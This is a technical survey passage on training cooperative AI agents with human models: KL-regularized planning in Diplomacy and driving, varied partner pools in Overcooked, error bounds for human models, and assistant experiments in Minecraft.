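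Because everyone moves at once, the value of an action depends on what six other people are about to do. Jacob and colleagues had already extended KL regularization to simultaneous moves with an algorithm called piKL-hedge, which simulates the same turn many times. In each simulation, it samples an action for every player, updates the average reward of each player's options against the others' sampled actions, and recalculates the probabilities, which approach values proportional to anchor(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ). Each player's policy therefore adapts to the others' policies while staying close to the anchor.

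Changing λ shifted the program toward either realism or strength. With λ at 0.1, it predicted people's orders about as accurately as the clone did, but scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of the clone. With λ at 0.001, it beat a search with no penalty on both score and prediction. The small penalty improved play because a planner in this game gains from anticipating how others will really act.

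Bakhtin and colleagues replaced the single λ with a random draw in each round of the search, so that the agent plans for a population in which some players follow human habits closely and others mostly pursue reward. During play, the values ranged from 0.0001 to 0.1, and the agent chose its own moves with λ at 0.0001. On the first turn it used larger values, to open more like a person. They also ran this search throughout reinforcement learning, so that the network that estimates the value of a position learned from games among strong but human-like players.

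Without a continuing penalty for departing from human play, self-play gradually replaces human conventions with new ones, even when the agent starts out imitating humans. One comparison agent began with networks trained on human games and then learned through ordinary self-play. Its predictions of human moves got worse as training continued, while the regularized agent's stayed accurate.

The researchers then organized 200 games with 62 people. Each game had six people and one agent, and the people didn't know which player was the agent. The average score in a game is 14.3%. Two versions of the regularized agent, called Diplodocus, averaged 27% and 26% in 50 games each. A best response to the clone averaged 23%, and a self-play agent with no human data averaged 13%. On a skill rating that adjusts for opponents and starting positions, the two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third among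 the 43 players with at least five games. The best response ranked sixth, and the self-play agent ranked 32nd.

The gap between self-play and the other agents clearly shows the value of human data. The evidence for KL regularization over a plain best response is weaker, because each average has a standard error of about 4 points. More of that evidence comes from games among programs, where the two Diplodocus agents scored 29% and 28% and the best response scored 18%. Three expert players who judged the games without knowing which agent was which also picked one of the Diplodocus agents as the strongest and one as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

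### Driving with half an hour of human data

Diplomacy has a clear score, but a driving simulator's reward usually leaves out much of what people expect of drivers. If a car is rewarded only for reaching its destination, self-play gives it no reason to keep a comfortable distance or to choose one side of the road over the other. An anchor can supply some of these rules.

*Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) describes a driving policy, π, trained in self-play to stay close to an anchor policy. The researchers trained the anchor by behavior cloning on only 30 minutes of recorded driving. At each step of self-play training, they added a penalty, λ KL(anchor ‖ π), to the standard PPO objective. Because π drove every car, the same λ applied to the agent and to the drivers around it.

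They tested the policy in 10,000 new traffic scenes, first with copies of itself and then with one car under its control while the others replayed what real drivers had done. Without the penalty, the share of cars that collided rose from 8.9% with copies to 27.3% with replayed drivers. With the penalty, it rose from 6.4% to 14.7%. The clone collided about as often (14.4%), but it reached its destination only 44% of the time, compared with 76% for the regularized policy. In the training scenes, a λ of 0.06 brought cars 60% closer to the paths people had driven and reduced the share that reached their destinations by only 1 percentage point.

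Replayed drivers are a poor substitute for people because they can't react, so they won't brake for a car that is slower than the one in the recording. A policy could also do well with them by learning to avoid cars that never give way, and Cornelisse and Vinitsky found some evidence of this. Regularized cars that trained directly with replayed drivers collided with them less often (11.4%) than those that trained in self-play, although they reached fewer destinations.

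Computing limits had restricted the self-play cars to 200 training scenes. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) repeated the approach with a much faster simulator and 20 billion steps of experience, and measured how much human data the anchor needs. The table shows the percentage of test scenes with each kind of failure when the other road users are replayed. A collision is "at fault" if the controlled car caused it.

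| Human driving data | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Leaving the road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 10 minutes | 3.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 30 minutes | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 hours | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 30 hours | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

Thirty minutes of data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and more data made little further difference. A leading imitation model trained on 52 days of driving had an at-fault rate of 1.6%. The anchor also made the remaining collisions milder. The share of at-fault collisions with a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, above which serious injury becomes much more likely, fell from 23.3% without an anchor to 2.0% with one.

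Cars with an anchor left the road about twice as often as those without. Ten minutes of data also raised the total number of collisions, perhaps because anchored cars drive more slowly and replayed drivers hit them from behind. Anchored cars took 64 steps on average to finish a scene, compared with 38 for cars without an anchor. Part of the safety gain may come from this slower pace, and a designer might also be able to slow the cars by changing the reward. The half hour of data doesn't include the maps, starting positions and destinations, which came from recordings of real traffic.

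*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach to the anchor, using a large traffic model trained on a great deal of human driving. The large model receives the whole scene as input, while each car in self-play receives only its surroundings. *SPACeR* also rewards the cars for actions to which the large model assigns high probability. On a standard measure of how closely simulated traffic matches recorded traffic, the cars scored 0.741, compared with 0.710 for self-play without an anchor and 0.766 for the large model. The cars' policy is small enough to simulate traffic about ten times as fast as the large model, which matters when it serves as a training or test partner.

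### How good the anchor has to be

Planning can correct some of an anchor's mistakes. In Cornelisse and Vinitsky's training data, cars that repeated the recorded actions left the road more than 12% of the time, partly because the researchers had to infer steering and acceleration from noisy positions. The regularized policy left the road 2% to 4% of the time. It still copied some mistakes, and left the road more often as λ increased. Cornelisse and colleagues say it is still unclear how much the method depends on the anchor's quality.

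Results from Hanabi suggest that the answer depends on the task. Dizdarević and colleagues built their human proxies by cloning players from over 100,000 two-player and 46,000 three-player games, then improving the clones through self-play with a KL penalty. The clones were brittle, especially with three players, where they lost every point in 66% to 76% of games. After regularized training, this happened in fewer than 0.4% of games. The average score rose by 3 to 4 points with two players and by 14 to 16 with three, but in most cases the proxies were 3 to 8 percentage points less accurate than the clones at predicting people's actions. Training from the same clones without the penalty produced players that were weak, incompatible with human play, or both.

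They also applied the method to a much smaller set of 1,858 two-player games. When paired with the proxies, the resulting agent averaged 12.76 points, far better than the clone it started from (2.12) but well below a plain best response to a clone (19.41) and an agent trained with no human data (21.04). The proxies, which the same method had produced from the full set of games, average 22.76 with each other.

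Half an hour of recordings was enough to improve driving, but almost two thousand games were not enough for Hanabi. One likely reason is that drivers often have little to coordinate. In Cornelisse and Vinitsky's data, more than 70% of trajectories did not cross another vehicle's path. In Hanabi, nearly every hint depends on a shared convention. The planner can't learn a convention from a clone trained on too few examples of it, and a stronger penalty only keeps the planner closer to the clone's errors.

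## Training with many varied partners instead of one human model

Clones and anchors both depend on recordings of people, which are expensive to collect. Some researchers argue that an assistant can do without an accurate model of any particular person if it has learned to work with enough different partners, because a new person should resemble some of them closely enough for the assistant to cope.

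In this approach, the designer builds a pool of artificial partners, and the training program picks one at random for each game. The assistant learns to maximize its average score over the pool:

E[J(partner, assistant)], where E is the average over partners in the pool.

Each partner in the pool keeps its own habits for the whole game, unlike a memoryless clone, which blends the habits of different players. An assistant with memory can therefore score higher by noticing, for example, which way its partner goes around Coordination Ring and going the same way.

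### Partners at several levels of skill

Fictitious co-play, the 2021 method from Strouse and colleagues, builds its pool from ordinary self-play agents. The researchers trained 32 agents separately, with different random starting weights, so that they could settle on different conventions. They saved a copy of each agent before training, when it reached half its final reward, and at the end of training. These 96 partners stood for people of low, average and high skill. Saving the early copies required no extra training.

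The assistant then trained with this pool. The partners' policies stayed fixed, so only the assistant adapted. In the 2019 study's population-based training, the partners also kept learning.

Including the agents' early versions mattered more than the number of agents. In simulated games with a human proxy, the assistant's team delivered 10.6 soups per episode when the assistant had trained with all 32 agents and their early versions, and 4.7 when it had trained with the finished agents alone. Training with just four agents and their early versions, a dozen partners of mixed skill, led to 8.4 soups.

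Strouse and colleagues also recruited 114 people online to play 20 one-minute games each across the five kitchens, with assistants trained in different ways. The participants' bonuses, at 10 cents per soup, suggest that teams delivered about 3.4 soups per game on average. Teams with the fictitious co-play assistant delivered significantly more than teams with any other assistant (p < .001 for each comparison). Their lead was 7.8 standard errors over teams with an assistant trained with a human clone, 12.3 over those with a self-play agent, and 14.4 over those with an assistant trained without the early versions. People also preferred the fictitious co-play assistant, though only narrowly over the clone-trained one (p = .047).

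The assistant avoided some of the habits that caused trouble in 2019. It used both pots almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favored one. It also spent more of its time moving than the other agents did in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, which suggests that it and its partner blocked each other less.

The comparison with the clone was not very demanding, because each clone learned from only about 6,000 examples per kitchen, a third of what Carroll and colleagues had used. Fictitious co-play clearly beat an assistant trained with this clone, but a better clone might have made a better training partner.

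### Partners who want something else

The partners in fictitious co-play differ in skill and habits, but they all pursue the same reward. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) object that people often have their own preferences. Their example is a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where cooks can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, but the tomatoes are farther away. Every partner in the fictitious co-play pool learned to make only onion soup. When a person starts a tomato soup, the assistant trained with them adds onions, and the mixed soup is worthless.

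A larger pool of the same kind would probably not help, because tomato soup is a slower way to earn the reward and self-play has little reason to settle on it. Yu and colleagues therefore give each partner a hidden reward of its own:

hidden reward = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₘφₘ.

Each φ records whether a certain event has just happened, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup. Each w is a random weight and can be negative. A partner with a large positive weight on tomatoes will seek them out even when onions would earn more points.

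Each partner trains alongside a teammate that pursues the ordinary reward. Many sets of weights produce nearly the same behavior, so the researchers count how often each event occurs in a partner's games. They build the pool one partner at a time, adding the one whose counts differ most from those of the partners already chosen. In the final pool of 36, half the partners have hidden preferences and half pursue the ordinary reward. The assistant trains with all of them but sees only their behavior.

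Yu and colleagues prove that for any policy that doesn't adapt to its partner, some hidden reward makes that policy optimal. This guarantees little in practice, since a hidden reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal but gives training no reason to produce any particular one. The pool's variety depends on which events the designer lists and which weights the program tries.

The new assistant averaged 278 points in Distant Tomato with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes into pots. Assistants trained with three other kinds of pool averaged between 16 and 23 with the same partner.

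The researchers then divided 60 volunteers into five groups, one for each of five kitchens. The volunteers first played freely and ranked the assistants by how helpful they were, and then tried to score as high as possible. They clearly preferred the new assistant during free play. The scores depended on the kitchen:

- In Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, all the assistants scored about the same.
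- In Counter Circuit, the new assistant scored significantly higher and passed more onions across the counter.
- In Many Orders, a kitchen with three pots and several recipes, it averaged 383 points, while the others averaged between 317 and 324. It often used the middle pot, which the others tended to ignore.
- In Distant Tomato, it was the only assistant that ever added a tomato to a half-finished tomato soup. With people who preferred onions, it scored 340, close to fictitious co-play's 344.

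Training with partners who had hidden preferences therefore helped most in kitchens that gave people a real choice. The Distant Tomato result suggests that preparing an assistant for unusual preferences need not make it play much worse with ordinary players.

The assistant still maximizes the ordinary reward. It helps with tomato soup because a finished soup earns points. If a person wanted to line up dishes on the counter, which earns nothing, training would teach the assistant to work around that person. This falls short of the goal of assistance games, where the assistant tries to satisfy the person's preference.

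### What makes two partners different

A pool can also contain variety that makes no difference to a teammate. Two cooks may take different routes to the same onions, for instance, and work equally well with the same partner. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, point out that measures based on differences in players' actions would count these cooks as different. They instead count two conventions as different if players who follow them do badly together. Their method, CoMeDi, adds conventions one at a time, looking for a new one that maximizes

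J(new, new) − α × J(new, closest old),

where "closest old" is the existing convention that works best with the new one and α sets how much the difference matters.

On its own, this objective encourages sabotage. A player can put a plate in an odd place and see whether its partner picks it up. If the partner doesn't, the player treats the partner as a stranger and ruins the game on purpose. The two conventions then look incompatible even if they divide the work in the same way.

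To prevent this, Sarkar and colleagues start some training games with a random mix of moves from games with same-convention partners and games with strangers. The player isn't told when this opening ends and it must start earning reward with its usual partner. It can no longer be sure that a partner who reacts oddly to the plate is a stranger, so sabotage could reduce its own reward. In an Overcooked user study, an assistant trained on the resulting conventions outscored a self-play agent and an assistant whose training pool varied only in its actions.

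### Generating new partners

However a designer chooses the partners, a finite pool leaves gaps between them. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* describes GAMMA, a method that learns from recorded games how to produce new partners. It uses a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder reads a recording and summarizes the player's style as a latent vector z of 16 numbers. The decoder receives z and the game so far, and predicts the player's next action. Training maximizes

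log probability of the recorded actions − c × KL(encoder's distribution over z ‖ standard normal distribution).

The first term makes z informative about how a person or agent plays. The KL penalty, weighted by c, keeps the latent vectors close to a standard normal distribution, so a vector drawn from that distribution usually corresponds to a plausible player. For each practice game, the program draws a new z and uses the decoder as the assistant's partner. A vector between those of two recorded players can produce a partner with some habits of each.

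The recordings can come from artificial agents, people or both. To combine them, the researchers first trained the networks on 100,000 artificial games. They then encoded the human recordings and drew new partners from around their average latent vector. They also adjusted the decoder to fit the human data. The new partners are centered on human play but vary as widely as before.

The user study had 80 participants and used two kitchens, Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter. The second is a version of the first with both onions and tomatoes, where a wrong ingredient can ruin a soup. Each person played one-minute games with different assistants in random order. For each source of partners, the table compares assistants trained directly with that source and assistants trained with partners generated from it. "Maximum-entropy pool" is a variant of fictitious co-play that rewards the pool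 for acting in varied ways.

| Source of partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, generated | Multi-strategy, direct | Multi-strategy, generated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fictitious co-play | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| Maximum-entropy pool | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Human recordings | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |
| Maximum-entropy pool and human recordings | – | 91.1 | – | 93.1 |

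Generated partners helped in most cases, though the gain for the maximum-entropy pool in Counter Circuit could easily be due to chance (p = .64). With human recordings alone, the generated partners did worse than a plain clone in Multi-strategy Counter, but this difference was not significant either (p = .07).

A generator also can't make up for a strategy that is missing from its data. The CoMeDi pool for Multi-strategy Counter had no partners that used tomatoes. CoMeDi avoids including both onion cooks and tomato cooks, because the two can leave each other with a soup that neither can fix. The generated partners didn't use tomatoes either, and the assistant trained with them scored only 34.7.

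Comparing the last row with the generated partners in the maximum-entropy row gives the best evidence for the value of human data. Adding human recordings raised the score by 10.0 points in Counter Circuit and 4.8 in Multi-strategy Counter. The first gain is probably real (about 2.8 standard errors), but the second could be chance (about 1.2). Training with varied artificial partners had already produced most of the score, at least in these two kitchens.

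Using a small set of human recordings can also hurt an assistant's performance. In an earlier round of the study, the researchers adjusted both networks to the human data instead of only the decoder. The resulting assistant averaged 92 points in Counter Circuit but only 34 in Multi-strategy Counter, where adjusting only the decoder led to 104. They suspect that the networks overfitted to the few recordings from Multi-strategy Counter, the more complicated kitchen. In simulation, a stronger KL penalty largely solved the problem.

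### Recognizing the partner during play

An assistant trained with a varied pool still has to work out what kind of partner it has. In the methods described so far, it has to learn to do this from the reward alone. Two newer systems give it more help.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes TALENTS, which clusters the latent vectors from a generator like GAMMA's. Each cluster represents a type of partner, and one kitchen had 11 types. During training, the assistant receives its partner's type and learns to adjust its actions to each type.

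With a new partner, the assistant has to infer the type. It starts with equal weights on all the types and uses each to predict the partner's next action. After seeing the action, it updates the weights in two steps:

1. It multiplies each type's weight by p^η, where p is the probability that the type gave to the actual action and η controls the speed of learning. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1.
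2. It takes a fixed share of the total weight and divides it equally among all the types.

The assistant acts as though its partner belongs to the type with the largest weight. The second step, which redistributes some of the weight evenly among the types, matters when people change their approach. Without it, the weight of a type that had predicted badly for several minutes could become so small that it would take a long time to recover. TALENTS redistributes 40% of the weight at every update, so with 11 types, none ever falls below 3.6%. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a simulated game, a version without redistribution failed to adjust and earned less in the second half.

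The researchers tested TALENTS with 119 people in three kitchens from a harder version of Overcooked that has time limits on orders. Each person played three four-minute games, one with TALENTS, one with a GAMMA assistant and one with an ordinary best response to the pool. TALENTS scored significantly higher than both (F(2,166) = 5.76, p = .003 for the overall effect of assistant type). The 166 in brackets implies that about 86 people remained in the analysis after the researchers excluded inactive players. People also rated TALENTS as more trustworthy and easier to work with than the ordinary best response.

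In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) let the assistant learn about its partner over several games. They trained 36 partners with hidden preferences, along with a best response to each. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict what the best response to a given partner would do, based on the current situation and recordings of up to five recent games with that partner. With a new person, the assistant starts with no recordings and collects them as the two play, while the network's weights stay fixed.

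In simulation, CooT improved over its first 15 or so games with a new partner. When its partner was replaced, it took one to six games to recover. It did worse when it kept more than five past games, probably because the older ones no longer reflected how the pair played.

In the user study, 36 people each played eight consecutive games in Coordination Ring with each of four assistants. The average scores were 63.5 for CooT, 53.0 for an assistant trained with a maximum-entropy pool, 51.0 for a clone of the artificial best responses, and 40.5 for Yu and colleagues' method. The reported margins of ±9.5 for CooT and ±5.1 for the runner-up are wide, so CooT's lead in score is uncertain. The participants' preferences are more convincing, since 18 of the 36 chose CooT as the best partner, twice as many as expected by chance.

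CooT trained with partners from the same population as Yu and colleagues' method, so better partners can't explain its advantage over that method. The advantage probably comes from how CooT learned to use its experience with a partner.

### Partners that have to find another way

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, create varied partners without listing events or training a generator. They choose a situation that came up in earlier games, such as a cook standing in a certain spot with an onion, and penalize the partner for coming close to it:

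partner's reward = ordinary reward − c / (distance to the blocked state + ε).

Here c sets the size of the penalty, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The partner still earns reward for delivering soup, so it has to find another way to do it. A single network can act as many different partners because it receives the blocked state as an input. The assistant trains half the time with these partners and half with copies of itself, and it receives only the ordinary reward.

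A partner needs to reach some states to do its task well. If it can't approach the plates, for example, it can hardly deliver any soup. The program therefore estimates how much reward the partner loses when it has to avoid a state, and gradually chooses the states with the largest losses less often.

In a study with 40 people, each participant played 35 one-minute games, covering seven methods in all five original kitchens. State blocking had the highest average score in every kitchen and the fewest collisions per soup. Across the kitchens, its teams delivered an average of 2.9 soups per game, compared with 2.6 for teams with E3T, the form of self-play that adds randomness to the partner's actions. The average was 2.1 for the maximum-entropy pool, 1.4 for both fictitious co-play and GAMMA, and 1.2 for plain self-play.

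State blocking uses E3T's random actions and its prediction of the partner's next move, and E3T did nearly as well with people. The blocking itself may therefore account for only a small part of state blocking's advantage over the older methods. The gap was much larger in cross-play between AI agents, where state blocking averaged 279 points over the five kitchens and E3T averaged 126. But cross-play scores were a poor guide to performance with people. Fictitious co-play also outscored E3T in cross-play, averaging 224, yet its teams with people delivered little more than half as many soups as E3T's.

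### When variety makes the assistant too cautious

Training with a pool of mostly weak partners can teach an assistant not to rely on anyone. Suppose the assistant passes onions across the counter, and the pair makes 10 soups if the partner uses them but only 2 if the partner ignores them. If the assistant works alone, the pair makes 6 soups with either partner. When a fraction q of the pool ignores the onions, passing them yields 10 − 8q soups on average, so an assistant that can't tell its partners apart should pass onions only if q is below one half. If two-thirds of the pool ignores them, the assistant learns to work alone, and with a cooperative person the pair makes 6 soups instead of 10.

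An assistant that soon recognizes its partner can avoid most of this loss, which is one reason to build systems like TALENTS. But recognizing the partner doesn't help an assistant that never learned to play well. In simulated games in the Forced Coordination kitchen, TALENTS scored 57 points and GAMMA 48, while an ordinary best response to the same pool scored 79. The researchers suggest that the generated partners were often ineffective or uncooperative. Since neither cook can deliver a soup alone in this kitchen, an assistant with such a partner earns little reward and learns little about the task. TALENTS made this worse by practicing more often with the partners it scored badly with.

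Kang and colleagues' experiments suggest a similar drawback. In Counter Circuit, plain self-play agents averaged 158 points when paired with copies of themselves, compared with 103 for fictitious co-play assistants and 66 for GAMMA assistants. These scores may exaggerate the problem, since two agents that have both learned to follow may wait for each other to lead. State blocking averaged 246 in the same test, so variety doesn't have to make an assistant less capable. However, state blocking did worse with unfamiliar partners when the researchers raised the penalty too far, blocked too many states at once, or stopped avoiding the most damaging states.

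People may also notice when an assistant is too independent. One participant in the study by Strouse and colleagues preferred partners who accepted tomatoes and plates from them, and found it difficult when partners worked on their own.

### What takes the place of human data

The case for doing without human data depends largely on how these assistants compare with ones trained on recordings of people, and the two user studies that tested this had opposite results. Strouse and colleagues found that fictitious co-play beat training with a clone. In the GAMMA study, the clone-trained assistant scored about twice as high as the fictitious co-play assistant in both kitchens. In each study, the method that did worse had less data or training than its inventors had used. Strouse's clones had little data, while the GAMMA study built its fictitious co-play pool from 8 agents instead of 32 and trained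 the assistant for a tenth as many steps. The user studies of TALENTS, CooT and state blocking did not include an assistant trained with a clone of human play, so they show progress over other artificial pools but not how these methods compare with training on human data.

Methods without human data also rely on the designer's assumptions about people. Fictitious co-play includes partners that act at random. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) assumes that people have at least basic skills, so it keeps agents that earn 35%, 70% and 100% of the best reward. Yu and colleagues have to decide which events a person might care about. A list of cooking events leaves out, for example, a preference for keeping away from the other cook. Kang and colleagues chose a different penalty for some kitchens, based on how well the assistants worked with other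 AI agents.

Recordings of human play can guide the design of the partner pool even if the assistant never trains on them. Strouse and colleagues chose a pool of 32 agents after testing different sizes with a proxy cloned from human play. This use of recordings takes far less data than training an accurate human model, but the designer still needs some evidence about people to judge whether the pool varies in the right ways. In the GAMMA study, the assistant that combined a varied pool with a few dozen human recordings had the highest average score in both kitchens, although its lead over the clone-trained assistant in Multi-strategy Counter was not significant (p = .43).

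## How errors in the human model limit the help that is learned

A human model will differ from the person the assistant eventually meets, whether the model comes from recordings, a reward or a varied population. A simple bound shows how much less helpful this difference can make the assistant in the worst case. Experiments in Minecraft show that the loss in helpfulness depends on what kind of errors the model makes as well as on how well it predicts people.

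### What good prediction guarantees

Total variation distance measures how far apart two policies are in a given situation. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they assign to each action. If the distance is 0.01, one can correlate the policies' random choices so that they take the same action 99% of the time.

Suppose that a human model and a person are at most ε apart in every situation that can come up, and that the team earns between 0 and R_max on each of T steps. Now imagine the same assistant playing one game with the model and one with the person, with the random choices lined up. On each step, the two partners choose different actions with a probability of at most ε, so by step t the games have split with a probability of at most tε. Until they split, both teams earn the same. Afterward, one team can earn at most R_max more per step than the other.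 Adding up the steps gives

|J(person, assistant) − J(model, assistant)| ≤ R_max × (ε + 2ε + … + Tε) = ε × R_max × T(T + 1)/2.

This is a form of the simulation lemma, a standard result about planning with an inaccurate model of an environment. Here the human is the part of the environment that is modeled inaccurately. The loss can grow with T² because an early difference can affect every later step, which is also why a clone's errors compound.

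The bound applies to a fixed assistant. An assistant trained as a best response to the model can fall short of the best response to the person by up to twice that bound. This is because performance with the model can understate how well the best assistant for the person would do and overstate how well the trained assistant would do, each by up to the full bound.

In a 400-step Overcooked episode with ε = 0.01, the bound for a fixed assistant is 802 × R_max. The largest possible return is 400 × R_max, so the bound guarantees nothing. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) replaces tε with 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ, which is more accurate because it never exceeds 1. This lowers the bound to about 303 × R_max, but doubling it for a best response gives 606 × R_max, which again exceeds the largest possible return.

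Lobel and Parr also show that no general bound can be lower, using an environment where a single wrong transition ends all further reward. If a person had a 1% chance per step of ruining the rest of the game but the human model never did, the returns would differ by the full 303 × R_max.

The simpler bound guarantees that a best response loses no more than a tenth of the largest possible return only if ε is about 1 in 4,000 or less. Researchers can't check this directly. They usually measure cross-entropy, which averages over recorded situations, while the bound requires the model to be accurate in every situation that the assistant might create. Cross-entropy also includes the person's own randomness, which no model can remove. Even if researchers could subtract that randomness, they would be left with a KL divergence, and a divergence of 0.1 allows a total variation distance of up to 0.22.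 Guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.01 would require a divergence of at most 0.0002.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress has to come from changing what the simulator learns to get right, because these bounds can't be made much tighter. For a human model, the errors that matter most are those that mislead the assistant. For example, a model may leave out that a person building a house from blocks sometimes puts one in the wrong place and then removes it. This omission may do little harm, but it can do much more harm if the assistant treats the misplaced block as a clue to the design of the whole house.

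### Eight human models in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues built eight human models for the Minecraft building task and trained an assistant with each, which allows a direct comparison. They first recorded five people building houses in 18 episodes. In half of them, the person worked alone. In the other half, an experienced player helped without seeing the plan, and the two could communicate only by watching each other build.

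The researchers trained two of the models using only the reward, one with PPO and an entropy bonus, which approximates Boltzmann rationality, and the other with AlphaZero. Three were recurrent clones, fitted to the solo episodes, the assisted episodes or both. The last three used piKL, each anchored to one of the clones.

The table shows how well each model predicted people's actions and how much of a house it built alone. The researchers tested the clones and the piKL models on recordings left out of training.

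| Human model | Cross-entropy, solo episodes | Cross-entropy, assisted episodes | % built after 3 min | 5 min | 10 min | 20 min |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward-based, PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 79 | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| Reward-based, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 82 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Clone, solo data | 2.11 | 2.15 | 8 | 13 | 30 | 58 |
| Clone, assisted data | 2.13 | 2.06 | 10 | 18 | 40 | 71 |
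| Clone, all data | 1.89 | 1.99 | 9 | 17 | 41 | 71 |
| piKL, solo data | 2.18 | 2.37 | 25 | 40 | 66 | 82 |
| piKL, assisted data | 2.25 | 2.29 | 26 | 42 | 74 | 92 |
| piKL, all data | 1.98 | 2.20 | 26 | 44 | 75 | 91 |
| Real people | – | – | 25 | 42 | 80 | 95 |

The reward-based models build far too fast and predict people's actions very badly. The PPO model's cross-entropy was higher than 9.9, which is what guessing uniformly among 20,000 actions would give. It did worse than guessing because it was confident about actions that people did not take.

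The clones have the opposite problem, in that they predict people's actions well but build too slowly. The best one typically gave a probability of about 15% to the action a person took, which is good for a task with so many options, but after ten minutes it had built only half as much as a real person. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to compounding errors. Adding planning almost closed the gap in speed and made the predictions only slightly worse, as measured by cross-entropy.

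The cross-entropy figures for piKL come from a slightly different policy than the one the search produces. The search gives zero probability to any action it never tries, and a single such action in the recordings would make the cross-entropy infinite. The researchers therefore used the formula for the policy that the search would approach after infinitely many simulations, which gives every action some probability. They also used this policy to train the assistants.

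They also varied the design of the best clone and the strength of the search. Block swapping randomly exchanges block types in the training examples so that the clone doesn't memorize particular materials. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, which also discourages memorizing. A larger c_PUCT keeps the search closer to the clone.

| Version | Cross-entropy, solo episodes | Cross-entropy, assisted episodes | % built after 5 min | 20 min |
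| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clone, all data | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17 | 71 |
| … without block swapping | 2.41 | 2.36 | 18 | 62 |
| … without dropout | 2.56 | 2.44 | 14 | 49 |
| … without recurrent memory | 2.13 | 2.12 | 21 | 70 |
| … without its own previous action | 2.40 | 2.36 | 22 | 71 |
| piKL, c_PUCT = 50 | 1.91 | 2.08 | 36 | 88 |
| piKL, c_PUCT = 30 | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44 | 91 |
| piKL, c_PUCT = 10 | 2.28 | 2.61 | 60 | 92 |
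| Real people | – | – | 42 | 95 |

With only 18 episodes, the two measures against memorizing made a large difference to both prediction and building. Memory and access to the previous action helped the clone predict people but did not help it build. This makes sense if people tend to repeat their last action, since a clone can learn that pattern and predict more accurately without learning more about the house.

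Adding planning to the clone never improved its predictions of people, whereas in chess and Go a mild search predicted people slightly better than the clone alone. The researchers chose a c_PUCT of 30 because it matched people's building speed and raised cross-entropy only slightly. If they had chosen by cross-entropy alone, they would have used the clone without planning.

### Which models produced useful assistants

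Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistants with AssistanceZero, an extension of AlphaZero that plans with a network's predictions of the goal and the human's next action. After each batch of games, they trained the network on what had happened and on the actions the search chose, then used the improved network to guide the next batch.

The help an assistant learns to give depends on the learning algorithm as well as the human model. With a cloned partner, the best assistant trained with PPO built 7% of the house. An assistant trained with AssistanceZero built 27% and reduced the number of times the partner placed or broke a block from 200 to 158.

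The researchers then tested all eight assistants with all eight human models, with 100 episodes per pair. The table below averages the results over the three clones and over the three piKL models. A useful assistant should reduce the number of human actions without reducing the percentage of the house that gets built.

| Assistant's training partner | With clones: % built | With clones: human actions | With piKL models: % built | With piKL models: human actions |
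| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No assistant | 67 | 189 | 88 | 244 |
| PPO | 67 | 187 | 90 | 228 |
| AlphaZero | 66 | 183 | 86 | 214 |
| Clone, solo data | 74 | 166 | 88 | 207 |
| Clone, assisted data | 74 | 161 | 87 | 194 |
| Clone, all data | 76 | 162 | 90 | 205 |
| piKL, solo data | 75 | 173 | 90 | 185 |
| piKL, assisted data | 75 | 159 | 90 | 180 |
| piKL, all data | 76 | 162 | 90 | 182 |

The assistants trained with reward-based models hardly helped the clones. The assistants trained with piKL models helped most overall. They did about as well with clones as the assistants trained with clones did, and better with piKL partners, though that advantage may come from having trained with similar partners. The differences among the three piKL-trained assistants are too small to rank them.

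The reward-based models were also poor training partners when the assistants were tested with those same models. The PPO model took 389 actions alone and between 401 and 537 with an assistant, so even the assistant trained with it did not help. The AlphaZero model took 519 actions alone, 346 with the assistant trained with it, and 316 to 352 with the three piKL-trained assistants, even though they had not trained with it.

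Laidlaw and colleagues take the weak results of the reward-based models as evidence against modeling people as rational or Boltzmann-rational. They don't test why these models made poor partners, but their building speed may be a reason. The PPO model finishes most of the house within three minutes. It will soon place any block the assistant leaves alone, whereas the assistant loses a point for a wrong block. Doing little is therefore close to the best policy with this partner, but not with a person who at that point still has three-quarters of the house to build.

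A human model that makes too few mistakes also teaches the assistant to trust every action too much, just as setting β too high does. Suppose the assistant thinks the plan is equally likely to have stone or empty space at a location, and the human puts stone there. If the human model places one stray stone for every 1,000 correct ones, the assistant should now put the odds that the plan has stone there at 1,000 to 1. If real people place one stray stone for every 20 correct ones, the odds should be only 20 to 1. The overconfident assistant may extend a row of stone that the person never wanted.

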